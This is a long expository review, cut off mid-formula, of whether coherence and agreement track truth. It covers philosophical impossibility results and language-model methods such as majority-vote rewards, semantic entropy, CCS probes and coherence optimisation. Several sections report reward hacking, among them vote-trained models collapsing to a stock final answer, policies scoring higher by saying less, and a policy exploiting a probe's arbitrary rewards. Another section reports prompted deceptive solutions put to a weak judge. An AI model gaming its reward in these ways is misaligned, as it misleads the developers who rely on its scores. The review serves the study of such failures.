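Adding to a story can make it more coherent but less likely to be true, even when its author is honest. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued this in 1994 with a detective story. A detective has good evidence that Mr Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness says he was two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin. Adding the twin explains the conflict and makes the detective's beliefs more coherent. But the detective now holds all the old beliefs plus another that could be false, so they are less likely to all be true. Klein and Warfield concluded that coherence does not by itself make truth more likely.

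Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, accepts their proof as far as it concerns whole sets of beliefs. Olsson objects that the proof leaves out the reports. The detective found evidence of a twin rather than imagining one, and that evidence should count when we compare the two sets.

The encyclopedia's simpler version of the case, about an animal called Tweety, makes the difference easy to calculate. Tweety is picked at random from 100 animals: 49 birds that can fly, 49 non-birds that can't, one penguin and one ostrich. One witness reports that Tweety is a bird, and another that Tweety can't fly. Each witness affirms a true statement 90 percent of the time and a false one 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. A third witness, equally reliable, then reports that Tweety is a penguin.

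| | Bird, can't fly | Bird, can't fly, penguin |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before any reports | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Probability given the reports | 0.16 | 0.43 |

Before any reports, the longer story is half as likely as the shorter one, as Klein and Warfield's argument requires. After the reports it is more than twice as likely, because the third witness supplied new evidence. If a policy had invented the penguin to make the other two statements fit, there would be no third report, and their argument would apply in full. The reward for coherence is the same in both cases.

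In *Coherence and truth conducive justification*, Cross (1999) argues that Klein and Warfield's result does not refute BonJour's theory. According to Olsson, Cross reads BonJour as also requiring a system of beliefs to stay coherent over time and to give weight to observation. Olsson suspects that the observation requirement alone accounts for any link to truth.

### The impossibility results

Even when sources are independent and somewhat reliable, greater coherence doesn't guarantee that a set of reports is at least as likely to be true as a less coherent set from equally reliable sources. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, prove this for any coherence ranking that covers every pair of sets and depends only on the probabilities of the statements.

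Their proof uses two sets of three statements. Let a₀ be the prior probability that all three are true, a₁ that exactly one is false, and so on. Let x be a source's chance of reporting a false statement divided by its chance of reporting a true one, and define reliability as r = 1 − x. After all three reports, the probability that every statement is true is

a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

| | Set A | Set B |
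|---|---|---|
| All true (a₀) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Exactly one false (a₁) | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Exactly two false (a₂) | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| All false (a₃) | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Probability all true after reports, r = 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Probability all true after reports, r = 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

When sources are reliable, two false reports in one set are very unlikely, so the main danger is a single error, which affects set A more. Poor sources make two errors a serious possibility, and that affects set B more. A coherence measure that ranks A above B is therefore wrong when r is 0.9, and one that ranks B above A is wrong when r is 0.5. A measure that ranks them equally also fails, because Bovens and Hartmann require equally coherent sets to be equally credible.

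Olsson published a different proof in 2005, which requires only two witnesses who say the same thing. Measures of coherence differ in how they score such agreement. One measure, relative overlap, divides the probability that both statements are true by the probability that at least one is. It gives any two identical statements the maximum of 1. Tomoji Shogenji's measure instead divides the joint probability by the product of the separate probabilities:

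C(A, B) = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

On this measure, two witnesses who name the same suspect have a coherence of 10 if there are ten equally likely suspects, and 2 if there are only two.

Suppose each witness has some chance of knowing the culprit and otherwise names a suspect at random. If that chance is 50 percent, agreement on one of ten suspects is right with probability 0.93, against 0.90 for one of two, so the more specific agreement is more credible. If the chance is 10 percent, the probabilities are 0.33 and 0.60, and the order reverses. A measure that favours specific agreement therefore ranks these cases wrongly when the witnesses are poor, and one that favours vague agreement does so when they are good. Relative overlap avoids the problem only by giving every such case the same score. Olsson's theorem shows that, in general, no measure can both distinguish between such cases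 and always rank them by their probability of being true.

These results exclude a universal rule, and several replies look for a weaker one. Bovens and Hartmann consider their weakest premise to be the demand that every pair of sets be comparable. Their *Bayesian Epistemology* (2004) gives a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs unranked and keeps the link between coherence and credibility for the rest. Schupbach's *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism* (2007) questions what they hold fixed when comparing sets and argues that other plausible choices avoid the result. Olsson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that holding enough things fixed would make coherence track truth by definition.

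Staffan Angere's computer simulations, which the entry also describes, offer the most useful reply for reward models. On almost all of the established measures of coherence, the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one. That is enough to make coherence a useful proxy on ordinary answers. But a policy trained to raise its coherence score does not pick answers at random, and it may learn to produce the exceptions, which are more coherent but less probable.

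### Coherence as a training objective

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a more optimistic theory in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. Language models sometimes become more accurate without outside feedback, through methods such as debate between copies of a model or internal coherence maximization, which searches for labels that predict one another. Qiu and colleagues argue that these methods work because they all favour answers that fit together, exactly or approximately.

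Their definition starts with a prior model, usually a pretrained language model, and one answer to each question in a set. The model gives a probability to the first answer, then to the second given the first, and so on. Coherence is the sum of the logarithms:

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + … + log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

This is the logarithm of the joint probability of all the answers, and −χ is the number of bits needed to encode them using the model. In one of the paper's examples, the questions are which sauce someone uses on burgers and which on fries. For burgers alone, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise, with a probability of 0.35 against 0.30. But mayonnaise on both has a joint probability of 0.30, while mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries has 0.175, so the mayonnaise pair is more coherent.

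Qiu and colleagues then prove a guarantee for a learner that has N questions with correct labels, chosen at random. The learner picks the set of answers that does best on those labels after a penalty for low coherence. With probability at least 1 − δ, its accuracy over all the questions satisfies

accuracy ≥ 1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N), where G = −2χ(true answers) + log₂ e

G is small when the prior model predicts the true answers well. With 10,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed accuracy is 80 percent if the true answers take 100 bits to write down and 37 percent if they take 1,000. At 3,000 bits the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee.

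A further theorem shows that, among penalties of this type, the one with the highest guaranteed accuracy uses the prior closest to the distribution that generates the correct answers. The theorem applies to very unlikely bad outcomes, where δ is tiny compared with the probability of the answers themselves. The definition of coherence also assumes that the order of the questions makes no difference, which is only roughly true of language models. Qiu and colleagues stress that the penalty with the highest lower bound on accuracy may not perform best in practice, and they have not compared their penalty with others. They conjecture, with an informal argument, that maximising coherence alone, without the term for labelled accuracy, achieves the same result.

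### A small judge and a stronger model

One of their experiments tests whether coherence can expose errors that a weak judge would otherwise miss. GPT-5 wrote solutions to groups of about five related problems from HARDMath, a set of difficult applied math questions. It wrote some honestly and was told to make others wrong but convincing. The judge was Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 0.6 billion parameters.

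As a baseline, the researchers added up the log-probabilities that the judge gave to each solution separately, and the deceptive solutions scored higher. The researchers then subtracted this sum from the coherence of the whole group. The difference measures how much the solutions help to predict one another, and is the logarithm of Shogenji's measure, extended to more than two statements. The honest solutions scored higher on this measure, even though the judge could hardly have followed the mathematics.

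The result is interesting, but the baseline is weak. The researchers call it "LLM-as-a-Judge", yet it measures how predictable the text is, whereas a judge model is normally told to assess whether an answer is correct. They compare the two methods in a scatter plot and give no error rate for either. The deceptive solutions also came from a prompt, so they may differ from errors a model makes unprompted or learns during training.

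Qiu and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a deceptive solution fits badly with related solutions because it has to avoid true statements that would expose it. They then equate plausibility across many related questions with truthfulness, which the experiment does not support. Correct solutions to related problems share methods, while five separately invented errors probably have little in common, so the correct group would be more predictable. If the wrong solutions all followed one false rule, each could be just as predictable from the others. Krestnikov's small models stopped favoring correct mathematics in nearly every such case. A fairer test would include groups of solutions that share a single mistake.

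In another experiment, Llama-3.2-1B answered 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, then repeatedly revised some of its answers with the others in view. Over 40 rounds, average accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 percent in the best setting. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9 percent, but identifying that round requires an answer key. On 200 problems outside this process, accuracy rose from about 30 to between 38 and 40 percent. Coherence can evidently help a model that already solves some of the problems, because correct worked examples make further correct ones more likely.

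### Truth or fit with the prior

The same procedure can also settle on something unrelated to accuracy. Qiu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku revise its answers to twelve scientific and four emotional questions for 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers chose this setup because it showed the effect most clearly, and they measured style rather than correctness. Still, the result shows that answers can become more alike without their science getting better.

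The guarantee concerns truth because the N labels are correct. It depends on the prior through the number of bits the prior needs to encode the true answers. Qiu and colleagues recommend using a pretrained model as the prior because, they argue, its training data are the largest sample of the distribution that generates correct answers. But those data are human writing, which includes misconceptions. Where many people repeat the same falsehood, a model that predicts their writing better may be less accurate about the facts.

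They accept that coherence optimisation can select a coherent falsehood if the prior is not truthful enough. They require the true set of answers to take fewer bits to encode than the average set drawn from the prior, but this does not ensure that the true set is selected. Suppose the prior assigns probability 0.30 to the true set, 0.35 to a set based on a popular myth, and 0.01 to each of 35 other sets. The true set takes 1.7 bits and the average set about 3.4, so the prior meets the condition. But the myth-based set takes only 1.5 bits, so it is the most coherent and maximising coherence selects it. Correct labels for some of the questions on which the two sets differ would be evidence against the myth, and the proof relies on such labels.

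## Consistency within an answer and agreement across answers

Qiu and colleagues' guarantee needs correct labels, but developers often turn to consistency because they lack such labels. A reward model that reads a single answer can respond to how well the answer's steps fit together, even if developers trained it to predict correctness. A scorer can also collect many answers to one question from the same model and reward the ones that match.

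### What a reward model responds to in one answer

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested four reward models on five sets of mathematics problems, ranging from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad questions (OlympiadBench). Three of the models were process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Two of these were Skywork models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the third was built on Llama 3.1 8B. The fourth model was an outcome reward model, also built on Llama 3.1 8B.

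The researchers deleted or altered parts of the input and measured how much the smaller Skywork model's score changed. Deleting the question changed it least. Deleting the second half of the solution usually changed it more, and deleting everything except the final answer changed it most. Keeping the solution but replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed the score more than deleting the question did.

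They also used the reward models for best-of-n sampling. The smaller Skywork model chose among the Qwen answers, and the Llama outcome reward model chose among the Llama answers. The table gives average accuracy over four of the test sets.

| Input to the reward model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, best of 16 (%) | Llama-3.2-1B, best of 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
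| Solution only | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| Solution with another problem's question | 65.4 | 24.0 |
| Question and first half of the solution | 64.6 | 32.6 |

Without the question, selection kept about four fifths of its gain for Qwen, where the gain was small, and about seven tenths for Llama, where it was larger. Xu and colleagues go somewhat beyond this evidence when they conclude that reward models mainly assess coherence and not the quality of the reasoning. A solution usually repeats the problem's numbers and states what it is solving for, so a reward model can recover much of the question from it. Pairing solutions with the wrong question also eliminated the whole gain for Llama, so that reward model did use the question when it had one.

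A scorer given only the solution can't check whether it solves the right problem. If a solution uses 21 instead of the 12 in the question and calculates correctly from there, its steps are all consistent. A math question contains the numbers that would expose this mistake, but a question about when *Cry Pretty* went Gold doesn't contain the date, so comparing the answer with the question can't expose a false date.

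### From repeated answers to a score

To improve reasoning, Wang and colleagues' self-consistency method (2022) has a model answer a question several times and takes the most common answer. Hallucination detectors later used the same kind of comparison to find likely errors. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes SelfCheckGPT (2023) as sampling several responses from one model and measuring whether they agree, without using external knowledge. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures how much the answers differ in meaning. Both detection methods assume that a model's answers vary more when it hasn't learned the relevant fact.

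The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question k times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Group the answers by meaning. In Kuhn and colleagues' method, two answers belong together if each entails the other, so "October 23, 2018" and "the 23rd of October 2018" form one group.
3. Compute either the share of answers in the largest group or the entropy over all the groups.

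Suppose ten answers about *Cry Pretty* give October 23 six times, November 23 three times and September 23 once. The largest group has a share of 0.6. The entropy is

H = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.30 bits

Lower entropy means more agreement. It is 0 if all ten answers match and 3.32 if they all differ. Entropy also reflects how the minority answers are spread, which the largest share does not. If six answers give October, the largest share is 0.6 whether the other four agree or not, but the entropy is 0.97 if those four all give November and 1.77 if they give four different dates.

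If six answers instead give November and three give October, the share and the entropy are the same, although the most common answer is now false. Agreement establishes that the model's answer is stable, which is evidence of truth only to the extent that this model's stable answers tend to be true.

Stability also depends on the sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Suppose the model picks the month in a single step, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The answers now agree much more often, although the model has no new information.

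### Rewards anchored to a fixed model

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) built preference data from agreement across sampled answers. GPT-3.5 split each response into claims and rewrote every claim as a question, so that "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" became "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" Llama-1 7B then answered each question 20 times. A claim's score was the share of those answers that matched the most common one, and a response's score was the average over its claims. In every pair of responses to a prompt, the higher-scoring one became the chosen response for DPO.

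A claim gets the largest group's share even if it doesn't belong to that group. If 18 of the 20 answers say October, a response that says November also gets 0.9 for its date. The score therefore rewards a response for discussing subjects on which the model's answers are stable, and only indirectly for giving the stable answer.

Tian and colleagues compared this with pairs of responses ranked by how well Wikipedia supported them. The table shows the number of correct and incorrect claims per response for Llama-2 7B, measured with FActScore.

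| Training | Biographies: correct / incorrect | Biographies: accuracy (%) | Medical answers: correct / incorrect | Medical answers: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1 | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5 |
| Pairs ranked by agreement | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6 | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4 |
| Pairs ranked by Wikipedia support | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5 | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3 |

Training on agreement removed about 60 percent of the errors in biographies, as measured against an outside source. But the number of correct claims fell slightly, while training on Wikipedia support raised it. This is what one would expect if training on agreement mainly teaches a model to leave out guesses. The gains were less reliable in medicine. With Llama-1, accuracy on medical questions rose only from 63.0 to 64.2 percent, and errors per answer increased. The researchers had people check the model trained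 on Wikipedia support, but not the one trained on agreement.

Tian and colleagues computed all the scores with a fixed model before training began, so the policy could not raise its reward by making its own answers more uniform. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, also tied their reward to a fixed base model, but they trained the policy on answers it generated during training. They defined consistency as a match between the claims the policy makes and the facts the base model can state reliably.

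To find those facts, Li and colleagues sampled eight responses to each question from the base model, extracted the claims and checked them against Wikipedia. They put the supported claims on a checklist for the question, and used both supported and refuted claims to train a small truthfulness reward model. That model then scored the policy's claims without any documents, though its training labels came from retrieval. They recognise that the base model's knowledge may be wrong, and rely on the Wikipedia checks to correct it.

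With Qwen2.5-14B, the full reward raised FActScore from 46.8 to 61.2 percent. The truthfulness term alone raised it to 69.6 percent but greatly reduced coverage. On LongWiki, a test of long answers based on Wikipedia, the truthfulness term alone raised precision from 43.5 to 72.4 percent, while recall fell from 66.1 to 36.9 percent. Adding rewards for covering the checklist accurately brought precision to 55.2 percent and recall to 68.1 percent. A policy can evidently raise its truthfulness score by saying less, as it can with a reward for agreement.

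### Majority votes as rewards

Other methods compute agreement among the policy's own answers, so the reward changes as the policy does. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, call their method test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions without seeing the correct answers. For each question, the policy writes 64 answers, and the most common one becomes the label. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise.

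The gains in mathematics were large. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on the broader MATH-500. The model can become more accurate than its initial majority vote because the labels improve along with its answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the changes were much smaller, ranging from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.9 across the six models in Zuo and colleagues' main comparison.

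In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) also had the model write its own problems. One copy proposed problems and another answered each four times, earning a reward for answers that matched the majority. Accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 79.1 to 94.8 percent on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0 to 60.0 percent on linear equations. But a reward for correct formatting alone raised the equations score to 55.3 percent, so formatting could account for about 70 percent of that gain. On multiplication, formatting alone reached only 82.6 percent, so the vote clearly helped. The figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers report the best test accuracy from each training run.

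Voting can help even when the winning answer is false. Suppose ten answers to a question include the true answer once, one false answer three times, and six other false answers once each. Rewarding the most common answer gives the wrong reward to the three matching false answers and to the true one, but it correctly gives nothing to the other six. Six of the ten rewards are therefore correct. Training on all ten discourages six different errors, although it also encourages the most common one.

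The same arithmetic makes overall reward accuracy a poor warning sign. In *TRUER*'s (2026) audit of vote-based rewards for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, 82 percent of the reward errors in the last stage of training were rewards for wrong answers, but overall accuracy stayed high because many other wrong answers correctly received zero. Whether such errors do lasting damage depends partly on how they combine. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors across a training batch have a shared component. Unrelated errors push the model's weights in different directions and can largely cancel, but a shared error accumulates.

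### How votes harden and collapse

On a single question, voting amplifies whichever answer is already ahead. Suppose a model gives a false answer with probability 0.6 and the true one with probability 0.4, and each round of training doubles the odds of the answer that wins the vote. If the false answer keeps winning, its probability rises to 0.75 after one round, 0.86 after two and 0.96 after four. The true answer would have risen in the same way if it had started at 0.6.

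Taking more samples here makes the false answer more likely to win the first vote. It wins 65 percent of the time with three samples and about 98 percent of the time with 101. A larger vote more reliably picks the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is true. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states the general result that, under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the initially most likely answer converges to 1.

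Voting can also fail across questions, because a policy that gives the same answer to every question always agrees with itself. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. At first, training on votes improved test accuracy about as fast as training on true answers, and accuracy peaked at roughly double the base model's. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 problems, the peak came after 400 to 600 steps, and then accuracy fell sharply. When it fell, the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by a stock final answer that hardly depended on the question.

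Sometimes the reasoning stays correct and only the final answer goes wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science problems with majority-vote rewards. In one, about preparing a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose. In the other, about the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula. It then gave 0 as the final answer to both problems and got the full reward each time, because all its other attempts also ended in 0.

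*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that after a vote-trained model collapsed on mathematics, its scores on coding and general knowledge stayed about the same. This suggests that the model had learned to exploit the reward through its final answers and kept most of its abilities. Models trained to be confident or to have low entropy did worse on those other tasks too.

Agreement also rises during ordinary training, because a model that learns the right answers gives them more consistently, but it rises faster under voting. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-7B was trained on AIME problems, the share of answers that matched the majority grew much faster under voting than under true labels. A developer who watched only agreement would have concluded that voting was working better.

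Some remedies monitor the votes for warning signs. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that tracks the leading answer's share of the votes and how often that answer changes, in order to intervene before a false majority becomes permanent. These statistics can show that a vote is settling, but not whether the answer it is settling on is true.

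Other remedies bring in outside information. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training. The method in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with a tool, which can overturn a popular false one. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues acknowledge that without external guidance nothing corrects a model that keeps converging on the same wrong solution.

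### Votes on reasoning steps and on judgements

Agreement should work best when a model can state a fact correctly but sometimes gets it wrong. Hu and colleagues looked for such cases in Qwen3-4B-Instruct's reasoning on 2,500 problems. When a stronger model found a factual error in a solution, it asked Qwen about the disputed fact in a separate question. Qwen got the fact wrong during its reasoning but right when asked separately in 22.8 percent of all the problems, and got it wrong both times in only 3.8 percent.

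Their training method compares each step of a solution with seven other attempts at the same problem. The policy itself labels each of the other attempts as entailing the step (+1), contradicting it (−1) or doing neither (0). Attempts with a correct final answer get a weight of 0.8, and the rest get 0.2. The method therefore needs an answer key, and the consistency scores only adjust how much credit each step receives.

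The method beat the next best one on three small models, by 1.0 to 1.8 points on average across seven tests of mathematics and hallucination. About half of the largest lead comes from the equivalent of two extra problems on AIME 2025, so that lead is fragile. The share of problems in which the model made errors on facts it knew fell from 22.8 percent before training to 16.9 percent after, but ordinary training on correct answers might have achieved some of that reduction.

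Developers can also train a judge on its own votes. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with generative reward models, which write a critique of two answers before choosing one. The model judges each pair eight times, and each vote counts as −1 for the first answer or +1 for the second. The method adds the average of these votes to the average of the labels from earlier rounds, and the sign of the sum becomes the new label. If three of the eight current votes favour the second answer, their average is −0.25. If the earlier labels average +0.5, the sum is +0.25, so the new label favours the second answer even though most current votes favour the first. Critiques that resemble the others also earn a small bonus.

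Qwen3-8B's average over five reward-model benchmarks rose from 70.9 to 73.5 percent, compared with 72.5 percent after training on human labels and 71.7 percent with simple majority voting. Without the record of earlier labels, the average fell to 70.4 percent, slightly below that of the untrained model. But the record also makes a label harder to change, so a bias the judge had from the start could persist.

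The method still depends a little on human labels. Liang and colleagues first removed every comparison on which all eight of the model's judgements matched the human choice, which concentrated training on the cases that were difficult for the model.

Liang and colleagues also tried replacing the bonus for similar critiques with one for confidence, measured by the probabilities the model gave to its own words. Qwen3-4B's average on two of the benchmarks fell from 68.2 percent to between 65.4 and 65.5 percent, below the 66.7 percent it scored with no bonus for critiques. They attribute the drop to the model becoming confident in wrong words and producing more uniform output.

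### Errors that a model repeats every time

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's answers agree but are wrong, using models that had not been trained for consistency. They took a model's most likely answer to each question and 15 further samples at a temperature of 0.5. A wrong answer counts as a self-consistent error only if all 16 answers mean the same thing. This standard is strict, because an error that appears in 15 of the 16 answers counts as inconsistent even though it would win a majority vote.

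They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Sampling therefore misses a larger share of errors in larger models. For example, if inconsistent errors fall from 30 to 10 percent of answers while self-consistent errors stay at 5 percent, the self-consistent share of all errors rises from one in seven to one in three.

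The researchers then tested several error detectors. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions. Each figure is the probability that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Model's own estimate that the answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
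| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe of the model's activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe plus a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy's failure follows almost directly from its definition. If every sample means the same thing, the entropy is zero, and no right answer can score lower. The other detectors don't compare samples, so their results are more informative. They all did worse on self-consistent errors, including the probe, which was trained on labelled right and wrong answers. Tan and colleagues don't establish the cause, but suggest that common misconceptions in the training data may be responsible.

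### Errors that several models share

A second model can help if it makes different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore had another model read each answer, trained a probe on that model's activations, and combined the two probes' scores. This raised detection of self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87 in the table above.

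Independence may explain only part of the improvement, because some of the second models were also much larger. The original probe scored 0.83 on answers by Qwen2.5-7B. Adding Llama 3.1 70B raised this to 0.88, but adding Qwen2.5-72B, which is from the same family as the tested model, raised it to 0.87. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model from either family raised it only to 0.84–0.85. A larger model's greater knowledge seems to matter at least as much as coming from a different family.

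Other measurements show much more overlap between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, did so on more than 99 percent of the questions they both missed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) covers 37 models and more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions, 160 of which every model missed. If the models had picked wrong options at random, about 23 percent of them would have chosen the most popular one. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others, 36 did.

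These findings are compatible with the 9.6 percent because the percentages are based on different sets of questions. Tan and colleagues included every question on which the first model repeated an error, even if the second model got it right. The other studies included only questions that both models missed. For example, if the second model missed 15 percent of Tan and colleagues' questions and gave the same wrong answer as the first on two thirds of those, the overlap would be 10 percent.

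Disagreement between two models is therefore a useful reason to check an answer. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent, as the witness argument assumes. Agreement may also become less informative as models improve. In the *Correlated Errors* data, more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong.

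## Reward models trained on coherent labels

When a model makes the same mistake every time it answers a question, comparing those answers can't expose it, but comparing answers to many questions might, because a false belief can contradict other things the model has learned. A coherent labelling marks every claim in a set as true or false, with labels chosen to fit together without anyone checking them. Developers can train a reward model on these labels as if people had supplied them. But a set of claims usually has more than one coherent labelling, and the reward model learns whichever one the search for labels finds.

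### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for such labels inside the network. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts with yes-or-no questions and doesn't need their answers. It turns "Are cats mammals?" into a contrast pair, the question followed by "Yes" and the question followed by "No". Exactly one text in each pair is true.

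A language model reads both texts, and the researchers record its internal activations. The two recordings differ because the texts end in different words and because one text is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the words, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" recording and the average "No" activation from each "No" recording. A probe then turns each result into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average of this loss:

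L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A probe that assigns 0.5 to everything has a loss of 0.25, but would have zero loss without the second term.

The loss is zero whether the two probabilities are 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, so a probe that gets every question wrong has the same loss as one that gets every question right. Burns and colleagues mostly reported whichever orientation was more accurate on the test questions, which requires labels. They also describe a way to choose the orientation that in principle needs no labels. A reward model with the wrong orientation would reward false answers.

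Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained on correct labels. A prompt full of wrong answers lowered UnifiedQA's own accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The activations evidently still carried information about the right answers when the model's output became less accurate.

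### Other features that satisfy the loss

Burns and colleagues assumed that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that every yes-or-no property of the questions can produce a consistent feature. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to questions that mention cats, and the reverse to all others. It would answer "yes" to "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?" but "no" to "Are dogs mammals?" Two of these answers are wrong, but the loss is zero on all three.

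This is the same underdetermination problem, with a consistency loss in place of raters. Farquhar and colleagues note that their proof shows only that such probes exist. Training may never find them, and most of them may not be expressible as simple probes.

Their experiments show that training does find some of them. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods fell to 50 percent accuracy on the reviews, which is chance. The simpler methods had learned to detect the added word instead, and CCS had done the same in many of its runs, sometimes perfectly.

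Real data rarely contain anything so crude, so the researchers next added the opinion of a character called Alice to each review. The probes then predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched. In a subtler version, Alice gave no opinion on the text being classified, but earlier examples showed her misclassifying texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, then gave wrong answers about companies but remained accurate on other topics. The simpler methods mostly stayed accurate.

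One of those methods, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the direction in which the activations vary most and ignores consistency. It still agreed with CCS more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would agree with each other. This suggests that CCS mainly finds the feature that stands out most in the activations, and that the consistency loss contributes little.

Farquhar and colleagues predicted that later methods would have the same problem even if they used more sophisticated tests of consistency. A model that predicts internet text well needs to represent what different political groups, cultures and superstitious people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs can be about as consistent as knowledge.

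### Truth probes as rewards

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Language Reward Models* (Macijauskas, 2023), a Cambridge master's thesis, was an early attempt to use such probes as rewards. A policy wrote an answer, and a separate language model read it along with a question about whether it was truthful. A probe then turned that model's activations into a reward.

Unsupervised probes were too weak to use as rewards. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, one closely related to CCS scored 0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on correct labels scored 0.94. With that probe as its reward, the chat model Vicuna 7B improved from 58.3 to 81.2 percent on QNLI. The thesis therefore shows that activations can supply a useful reward, but the information about which answers were true came from labels.

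Even the labelled probe was easy to exploit. It had learned to score "Yes" and "No" answers, and it gave nearly arbitrary rewards to anything else, some of them very high. The policy produced more of these malformed answers until Macijauskas fixed their reward at −1.

### Internal coherence maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces internal coherence maximization (ICM), a method that searches for labels instead of a direction in the activations. It uses a pretrained language model that has had no further training. ICM scores a complete set of labels using two quantities.

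The first is mutual predictability. To measure it, ICM puts all the other claims and their labels in the model's prompt, asks how probable the remaining claim's label is, and repeats this for every claim. It then adds up the logarithms:

P = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

Here xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label. The sum is high when the labels seem to follow a single rule that the model can infer from the examples.

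The second quantity, logical inconsistency, is the number I of contradictions between labels. Wen and colleagues use only simple rules, such as that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. The overall score is

U = αP − I

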